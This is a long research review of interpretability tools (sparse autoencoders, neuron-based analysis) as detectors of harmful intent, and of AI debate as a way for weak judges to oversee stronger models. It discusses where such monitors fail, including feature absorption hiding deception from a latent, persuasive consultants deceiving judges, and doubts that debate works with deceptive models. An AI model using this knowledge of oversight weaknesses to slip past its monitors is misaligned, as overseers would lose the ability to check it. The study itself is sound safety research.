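| One latent | Could not fit even the training data | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close after finetuning |
| About 20 latents | Near-perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

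Probes on a few latents learned the familiar data well but transferred worse than the linear probe. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting the linear probe to overfit. With five or more latents, the gap in transfer was generally small but did not close.

The last row of the table helps to explain why. For any weights $w$,

$$w\cdot\hat{x} = w\cdot x - w\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

so a probe on the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ misses whatever part of the signal lies in the reconstruction error. The toy autoencoder in the previous section rebuilt (3, 1) as (3, 0), with a normalised error of only 0.1. If harmful intent showed up only in the second number, no probe could have found it in the copy. In DeepMind's experiment, the original autoencoders cost the probe 0.0018 on familiar validation data and 0.048 on new data, about 27 times as much. In AUROC terms, a loss of 0.048 means ranking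 about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, where the probe on the original activations got at most one in 1,000 wrong. A test on familiar data alone would have missed almost all of this damage.

The autoencoders may have trailed the linear probe partly because they had not been trained on real conversations. DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues finetuned them on chat data, and also trained new ones from scratch on chat data alone. Both approaches helped by about the same amount. Finetuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe and reduced the loss from reconstruction on new prompts from 0.048 to 0.039. Neither resetting some of the latents before finetuning nor adding the probe's training prompts to the data made a clear difference.

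These comparisons varied the training data and the number of latents in the probe, so they give little evidence about whether a much larger dictionary would have done better. They are evidence against autoencoders as of 2025, whatever the cause, and Smith and colleagues list several possible causes. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. Or the right concepts may exist but the autoencoder learned them badly or left them out, which better training could fix. The autoencoder may also have represented the accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the real ones.

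The choice of task also limits the result. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left an autoencoder almost no room to do better. The team would have counted coming close by a different method as a success, but a harder task would have shown more about how much an autoencoder can add. The linear probe also had some help from autoencoders, which the researchers had already used to find and remove misleading patterns from the training data.

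### Other tests of detection and steering

Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment justified a change of direction, but other groups were getting similar results at the same time. The most similar study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared probes on latents with ordinary probes across a wide variety of datasets. Smith and colleagues summarise its results as showing that probes on latents rarely outperformed ordinary ones. Probes on latents had an advantage when many training labels were wrong, and possibly when there were few labels. They did better on simple concepts for which the autoencoder happened to have one highly relevant latent than on subtle concepts. Ordinary probes also did better on the out-of-distribution tests.

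This is stronger evidence than DeepMind's single task because an unlucky choice of concept is less likely to explain it. It also gives a funder a specific exception to ask about, which is that an autoencoder might be useful as a detector when an overseer has only a few dozen doubtful labels, though it has little use when there are thousands of reliable ones.

Anthropic's researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse. They trained the classifier on each latent's highest value across the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered through the text. DeepMind tried the same thing and gained little, perhaps because the model's activations at the end of the user's message already contained its information about harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the highest value can beat a probe that uses a single token, but does not consistently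 beat one that combines tokens using learned weights. The autoencoders' advantage may therefore have come from using the whole prompt, which a simpler tool can also do.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, as Anthropic did when it made Claude 3 Sonnet report errors in correct code. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared autoencoders with simpler ways of changing behaviour, including asking for it in the prompt, and the simpler methods did better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and the probing study as evidence that supervised methods often outperform learned dictionaries. Like the probing study, AxBench compared autoencoders with a different kind of tool, so it is evidence against using autoencoders for steering, but it doesn't show whether larger dictionaries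 steer better than smaller ones.

Any one of these tasks might be a poor fit for autoencoders, but Smith and colleagues were more troubled by how few good examples there were. They argue that if autoencoders were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic cases where they beat the alternatives. The successes with clear baselines mostly involved artificial settings or easy concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming).

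### Bigger dictionaries and better designs

One could object that these tests used today's autoencoders and that, judging by the scaling curves, future ones will be better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this objection directly in *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight metrics. Most of the results come from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

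Several of the metrics check whether the autoencoder keeps separate concepts apart. One measures feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so a pig should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. But training rewards using few latents, so the autoencoder can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", and then a pig activates only one. The second latent looks like a mammal detector and activates on cows, but not on pigs. An overseer watching a latent for deception could miss one kind of deception in the same way.

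Another metric starts with a classifier that is meant to identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender, typically 20, and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. If gender is spread over hundreds of latents, or shares latents with other concepts, switching off 20 does little to improve the classifier.

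| Metric | Most designs, as the dictionary grows | Matryoshka autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability score | Better | Better |
| Feature absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Removing a spurious correlation | Worse | Generally better |

So for most designs, the quantity on the usual scaling curve improved while the autoencoder got worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues think separation worsened because larger dictionaries split concepts into finer pieces. They also considered whether it worsened because 20 latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary, but the decline persisted when they switched off more latents.

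Matryoshka autoencoders are the exception. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from a small first block of latents alone, then from a larger block that contains it, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The first block has too few latents to include one for "pig", so it has to learn "mammal" properly, and later latents can add detail. With 40 to 200 active latents, this design was best on five of the eight metrics, and its lead in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. It was slightly worse than the leading alternatives on reconstruction at a given number of active latents, so someone choosing a design by its reconstruction curve would have rejected it.

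That is a serious problem even for someone who only wants to plan the next training run. It also counts in the technique's favour, because the decline with size depends partly on the design, and a fairly small change to the training loss reversed some of it.

Undertraining may explain some of the decline. Every autoencoder in the main suite trained on 500 million tokens, whatever its size, but by the trend OpenAI measured on GPT-4, a dictionary 16 times larger needs about six times as many tokens to finish training. The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on the profession test also did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents such concepts less robustly. Even a better autoencoder may do no better than a simpler tool, since Karvonen and colleagues note that baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's own tasks.

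The rising interpretability scores are also somewhat suspect. Researchers usually compute them as an average over randomly chosen latents, which, as Smith and colleagues point out, gives a rare latent the same weight as one that is always active. Suppose 9,000 latents are clear but each is active on only one token in 100,000, while another 1,000 make no sense and are each active on one token in ten. By this average, 90% of latents are interpretable, but a typical token would have about 100 active latents that make no sense and rarely a clear one. Weighting each latent by how often it is active avoids this problem.

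### Random dictionaries that score almost as well

If the usual metrics measure whether an autoencoder has found real concepts, one that has found none should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two ways.

The first experiment used artificial activations, so the true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations (a normalised error of 0.29), but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9%.

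The uneven frequency of features helps explain how so few of them can give such a good reconstruction. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An autoencoder can lower its error a lot by learning those and approximating the rest, and all four designs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. This fits what Anthropic found with the London boroughs.

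The designs differed even more in a simpler version where every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, a close relative that shares the budget of active latents across many tokens, closely matched only 3. This part of the study is therefore mainly about architecture, and TopK, the design behind OpenAI's scaling law, did best. The results also show that reconstruction error can't be used to distinguish the designs, since in the realistic version TopK found about five times as many features as the others at the same error.

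In the second test, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values and compared them with normal ones. In a "frozen decoder", the latents' directions stay random while the rest of the autoencoder is trained. In a "soft-frozen decoder", each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a "frozen encoder", the patterns that activate each latent stay random.

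In the main comparison, normal sparse autoencoders appear to offer little advantage over the baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing a few latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

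However, the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start, and training can turn that component in any perpendicular direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal, reaching a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% to 60% of the variation, against 85% for a normal autoencoder, and with frozen directions the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74.

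On single-latent detection, random directions sometimes did as well as learned ones, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will align with any given concept by chance. Karvonen and colleagues had found that their autoencoders clearly beat a baseline of 0.65, which came from probing single numbers in the raw activation. But there were only 2,304 of those numbers to choose from, so much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage may come from having more candidates.

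Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of the method itself, which seems right. A dictionary that scores poorly against random baselines may still be useful. But a high score on the standard metrics is weak evidence of usefulness, so a funder can reasonably ask for the same scores from a frozen version. According to the paper, training a frozen version takes about 12 hours on a single high-end chip.

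### Finding what nobody was looking for

To train a linear probe, someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. None of these comparisons tests that limitation, because their tasks come with labelled answers, which gives the probe an advantage. Supporters of autoencoders have always hoped that an unsupervised dictionary would reveal things nobody had thought to check.

In DeepMind's experiment, for example, the researchers noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, so only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe could have learned to treat questions as safe, and its score on similar data would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the autoencoder, short of reading through the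 data. They point out that because the problem was in the data, the same method would work with an autoencoder for a small open model, even if the detector were meant for a larger one.

Kantamneni and colleagues used latents similarly on a standard test of grammatical judgement. A single latent predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the official labels did, because so many of those labels were wrong.

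Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They ran a trained linear probe over ordinary pretraining text and read the passages with the highest scores, which exposed misleading patterns about as well as autoencoders did. If a probe meant to detect harmful intent gave its lowest scores to questions on every subject, for example, a reader would soon see that it was responding to whether the text was a question. Autoencoders are therefore useful for finding such patterns, but perhaps not necessary.

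Smith and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are most promising for exploring unexplained behaviour, where nobody has a hypothesis to turn into labels. They also mention signs of success in removing knowledge from image generators and in suggesting hypotheses about labelled text collections. In 2026 Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release with a different unsupervised tool, which translates activations into written descriptions instead of lists of latents (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

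The compute needed to train an autoencoder is also easier to justify for exploration than for detection. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,305 parameters, while one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders for the same model, with 73,728 latents, has about 340 million. That is excessive for detecting one known concept, but the same autoencoder can be reused for any number of later questions. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who want autoencoders for practical exploration might accept somewhat worse ones if they took much less compute to train, which would mean moving back along the scaling curve.

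### The model's own neurons

For exploration, the simplest alternative to an autoencoder is to study the model's neurons directly. A language model contains blocks called MLPs, and each neuron in them computes one number, its activation. The block then adds up

$$\sum_j h_j\,u_j$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $u_j$ is a fixed direction belonging to that neuron. This has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder. In a sense the model comes with a dictionary already, and it has no reconstruction error, because the model really does compute with it.

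Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts, so researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. Several studies have since challenged the idea that individual neurons can't be interpreted.

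Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They replaced every component outside a chosen set with its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of autoencoder latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. But those comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder circuits. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Results on two Gemma models gave further support.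 Verb agreement is a simple behaviour, but the study shows that much of an autoencoder's apparent advantage can come from a badly chosen baseline.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for it. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 7% more have two related functions. The essay also argues that much of what looks like a jumble developed through steps that make sense. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

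If that is right, it undermines the original reason for building autoencoders. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and bases the 90% on preliminary audits. The figure also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Anthropic's research supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", even though the inputs seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

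How many neurons would someone have to read? Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token to a few specialised blocks. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found two trends that point in opposite directions:

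| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

The same measurements would suggest that larger models are getting easier to read if plotted as a share of neurons, but harder if plotted as a number. The number matters more to someone who has to do the reading. It rose with size in all four families of conventional models that inneratom-ai tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them, whose sizes ranged from 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, the number is 286,000 neurons, or about 4,600 a layer. An autoencoder typically uses tens or hundreds of latents at one layer. This comparison makes the autoencoder look better than it should, because its copy usually damages the model's predictions by more than 2.9%, but it suggests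 that a short list of active latents may still be useful in a large model.

Neurons have so far shown much the same strengths and weaknesses as autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods. A trained probe is therefore still the better choice for detection when labels are available, whichever view of superposition turns out to be correct.

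For someone without labels, neurons are now the baseline an autoencoder has to outperform, and they need no extra training. That weakens the case for paying for larger dictionaries but doesn't settle the question, because neurons cover only what happens inside the MLP blocks. Researchers can train an autoencoder on the running total that all of a model's components add to, where many neurons may jointly produce a concept. The most useful experiment would have people use each tool for the same exploratory task on a large model, such as finding the question-mark problem in DeepMind's data, and compare what they found and how long it took.

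## Finding what the debate trend depends on

The debate curve is easier to interpret than the autoencoder curves because its vertical axis shows how often a judge picks the right answer, which is close to what an overseer wants. Khan and colleagues published it in February 2024 and won a best-paper award for the work that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It is harder to work out which features of the experiment the upward slope depends on, which matters because people who supervise future models may have to do without some of them.

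### A story the judge cannot read

The basic design, in which only the debaters can read the story, comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. They kept only questions that were answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time and by fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds. For each question they offered two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

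A debate between two copies of a model lasts three rounds, and in each round both debaters write up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing. They can mark passages as quotations from the story, and a program checks these against the text and labels exact matches as verified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In consultancy, a single model has to defend a wrong answer half the time, and the judge questions it between rounds. The consultant gets 300 words a round, so the total length is about the same as in debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the rater can't check the expert's claims.

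| What the judge has | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more (estimated) | 92.5% |

With the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, and consultancy closed about 13%. The human results come from only 47 questions, though 21 judges made 953 judgements on them. Khan and colleagues also ran several smaller trials while refining the set-up, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that compared them.

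### Measuring and varying persuasiveness

These results compare methods at one level of debater strength. To draw a curve, Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many strengths and a way to rank them. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers, so that neither could benefit from having the easier side. The researchers then found the Elo ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ that best predicted the win rates according to

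$$P(\text{debater 1 wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A debater with a 100-point rating lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. A developer doesn't need to know the correct answers to calculate the ratings, so they could rate debaters even on questions that nobody can answer.

The tournament had 20 debaters, made from four chat models using two methods. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, scores each version by how strongly it would favor the debater's answer after reading that version, and the debater uses the highest-scoring one. In critique-and-refinement, a critic that can see the story writes several critiques of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument.

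Best-of-N sampling worked better than critique-and-refinement, but the underlying model mattered most. On a scale where Claude 2.1's unaided arguments rated zero, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 rated −60. Doubling the number of arguments to 32 did not raise GPT-4-Turbo's rating further, but the researchers had also made its sampling more random, which may have lowered the rating.

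Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged these debates, and all three were more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings.

### Why accuracy need not rise with Elo

A debater that gets better at defending both answers equally will win more debates against others without making the judge more accurate. To see this, give each debater two ratings, $E^C$ for when it argues for the correct answer and $E^I$ for when it argues for the incorrect one. When it debates its own copy, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

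$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}$$

Only the difference between the two ratings matters, as three invented debaters illustrate:

| Debater | Rating when correct | Rating when incorrect | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −50 | 64% |
| B | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| C | 250 | 50 | 76% |

B would beat A in about 63% of debates, but a judge would do no better when two copies of B debate each other than when two copies of A do. The judge does better with C because most of C's extra strength is in defending the truth.

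Khan and colleagues found that real debaters resembled C. The more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer. The 76% accuracy in the main results corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. This finding supports the assumption behind the original proposal for debate, that the truth is easier to defend than a lie.

The evidence for a similar slope with human judges is much weaker. In a separate trial, people judged debates in which each of two weaker debaters argued against a copy of itself, and they were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo's debates. Their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' ratings were 139 points apart and the stronger one was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models. If so, a rating calculated from a model's verdicts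 may not be the right horizontal axis for plotting a human overseer's accuracy.

### Consultancy as a control

The upward slope could also arise because stronger models find better quotations and write more clearly, which might help a judge even without a debate. Consultancy can test this, because the consultants used the same kinds of models, stories and selection methods as the debaters but had no opponent. If better quotations and clearer writing explained the trend, more persuasive consultants should also have made the judge more accurate.

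More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that training has taught chat models to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which leaves more room to improve the bad arguments. The presence of an opponent in debate therefore seems to reverse the trend. This is stronger evidence for debate than the upward slope alone, and it is also a reason to worry about any training method that resembles consultancy.

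Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with debaters whose strength did not come from selecting outputs. They compared GPT-4 with people, many of them from New York University's debate team:

| | GPT-4 arguing | People arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

Only the ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, so these figures are suggestive at best. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when they argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

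But the downward slope under consultancy is partly arithmetic. If the judge sides with the consultant in a share $w$ of sessions, and $w$ is above one half, accuracy can't exceed $1.5 - w$, because half of the assigned answers are wrong. A consultant that wins 90% of the time therefore limits accuracy to 60%, and one that always wins reduces it to exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues added that last point to the data when fitting the line. Debate has no such limit, because one copy of the debater must lose whenever the other wins. So accuracy under consultancy had to fall once consultants became persuasive enough, and the experiment mainly showed that the decline had begun with the models of 2023.

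Assigning the answers also makes consultancy a weak competitor to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can artificially handicap consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo picked the right answer 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. If it had reported that answer, a judge who believed it would have been right far more often than the 76% achieved with debate. Debates are used because an overseer can't assume that a model will report honestly. But with assigned answers, consultancy shows what happens when the adviser is wrong half the time. Debate's advantage over a mostly honest adviser could be smaller or negative.

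### Conditions that could be carrying the trend

Every point on the curve shares several conditions, and the slope could depend on any of them:

| Condition | In the experiment | A task where it would be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Only the debaters could read the story | Checking a proof that the judge can also read |
| Verified quotes | A program compared quotations with the story | Arguing from a model's general knowledge |
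| Settled answers | Every reader with enough time chose the same answer | Deciding whether a research plan is worth pursuing |
| One dataset | All questions were about science-fiction stories | Reviewing code or medical advice |
| Strength from selection | Chat models wrote several arguments and another model chose one | Training a model to win debates |

Verified quotes are the condition with the most direct evidence. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, well above the usual combination, and least accurate with arguments alone, since a debater defending the wrong answer could then invent a story to fit it. They still allowed both, because that is more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

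The judge was less accurate with the debaters' words than with their quotes alone, so a simpler method in which two models each select passages for one answer might work better than a full debate. Stronger debaters used more verified quotes and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotes up. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from better searching of the text. Khan and colleagues tested quotes alone only with their strongest kind of debater, so their data don't show whether that method would have had an even steeper slope.

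The back-and-forth between debaters also seems to have helped model judges little. They did best after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument. Much of the benefit to model judges may have come from seeing evidence for both answers. Human judges did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

Two earlier studies with human-written arguments fit this interpretation. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the passage. Judges were more accurate when they also saw selected snippets of the text, but adding arguments for both answers did not improve their accuracy further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al.,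 2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with all the arguments and 74.8% with snippets alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In both of those studies, the judge could look at the passage, if only briefly. A judge who can't see it at all depends on the debaters, so almost any honest evidence helps. Elasky and colleagues infer from the weaker results with visible passages that part of debate's advantage on QuALITY comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Retrieving evidence is useful when a text is too long for the overseer to read, but less relevant when the overseer has read everything and still can't follow the reasoning.

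The questions also suited debates in which each side quotes the story. The researchers had removed any that readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, and the story contained everything needed to answer the rest. Even so, Khan and colleagues found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. That problem would probably be more common with questions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence.

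### Selection is a mild form of pressure

Best-of-N sampling only chooses among arguments the model was already likely to write. On the scale that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used in 2022 to measure optimisation against an imperfect reward model, picking the best of 16 gives $d\approx1.35$. In the invented example given earlier, the true score kept rising until $d=2.5$. Training a model to win debates could reach a much higher $d$ and might uncover tricks that none of 16 ordinary samples contains. So a curve that rises under best-of-N sampling is weak evidence about what training would do.

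The match between selector and judge mattered too. When the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4's base model as the selector but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell and its link with debater strength weakened. The base model presumably predicted less accurately what would persuade the judge. The researchers reused the old Elo ratings for the new debaters, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

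The debaters' safety training may also have made the truth easier to defend. Chat models sometimes concede when told to argue for a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues couldn't stop this entirely by changing the instructions. These concessions raise accuracy without any improvement in judging. If the judge would otherwise be 70% accurate and the wrong side concedes in one debate in ten, accuracy rises to 73%. The researchers therefore tuned the instructions to raise Elo ratings rather than accuracy.

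Concessions alone probably don't explain the upward slope. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments should discard concessions and so make the wrong side harder to beat. But a model trained to be honest may produce few good deceptive arguments, however many it writes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, which most need supervision.

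### Settings that did not work

Before trying QuALITY, the researchers used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard datasets, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of them, debate gave lower accuracy than the best way of asking one model directly. On difficult science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Debate also didn't improve the judge's accuracy when the weaker Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters, a setup closer to a human supervising a superhuman model.

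They suspected that a judge with access to all the information can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate, and that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. Even on QuALITY, the benefit depended on the judge. Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, said on the AI Alignment Forum that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave no clear signal with GPT-3.5.

Valentine also wrote that the rise in accuracy with Elo, the headline result, "was only tested in QuALITY", and that he would like to see someone try to replicate it on other data. He didn't regard the earlier failures as strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on those attempts and had not trained any models. That is reasonable, but the researchers moved to QuALITY after other settings had failed, and they recommend it partly because models rarely concede on its questions. Their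 result therefore shows that debate can work well in at least one setting, but gives little indication of how often it would work on a task chosen for other reasons.

Later tests on other tasks had less consistent results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that accuracy rose only slightly with debater Elo, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental evidence on debate as mixed.

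### What the curve supports

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* supports a narrower claim than its title. Debates between chat models become more informative when the models are made more persuasive by selection, provided that the judge can't read the text that settles the question and a program can check quotations from it.

Some oversight work does look like this. For example, a reviewer may need to know whether an AI agent opened a particular file, when the log of its actions is too long for anyone to read. Two models could debate the question by quoting lines that a program checks against the log. Khan and colleagues' results are a fair reason to try debate on such a task, with the quotes-only version as the baseline it has to beat.

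Extrapolating the curve to much stronger debaters is harder to justify. Elo ratings are relative to the other debaters and to the judge, so nobody knows where a superhuman debater would fall on the horizontal axis. Ratings from a stronger judge are also more spread out, which changes how much accuracy changes with each Elo point. The curve has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the model judge reached only 92.5% when it could read the whole story.

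The curve is a better reason to fund the next experiment than to fund a large programme built on debate. The conditions are specific enough to remove one at a time, for instance by showing the judge the story or by training the debaters to win. Valentine wanted to see a later generation of models debate in front of a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden, on tasks where the newer models were much better than GPT-4. If the debates did not improve on GPT-4's own answers, he would become less confident in debate.

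## Repeating the debate experiments with other tasks, judges and training

Later experiments first relaxed the condition that the judge could not read the story. Five months after Khan and colleagues published their curve, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which hid a text from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Their paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four models as judges. It also measured how well each judge did alone, which is the simpler alternative that debate has to outperform.

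| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, text hidden | The same, nothing hidden (text-only tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. In those rows, debate clearly helped when the text was hidden from the judge, but helped little or not at all otherwise. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge still did better when given the text than when judging a debate about it.

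The researchers rated five debaters by Elo and compared the ratings with the judge's accuracy. On the hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though less consistently than Khan and colleagues had found. The other tasks showed little trend, but the debaters' ratings also differed less on them, so this is weak evidence that no trend exists. Letting a debater pick the best of four arguments raised its Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. This casts doubt on the original curve, which relied partly on this method to produce stronger debaters. An independent replication with seven debaters also found that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy did not extend from hidden information to differences in reasoning ability.

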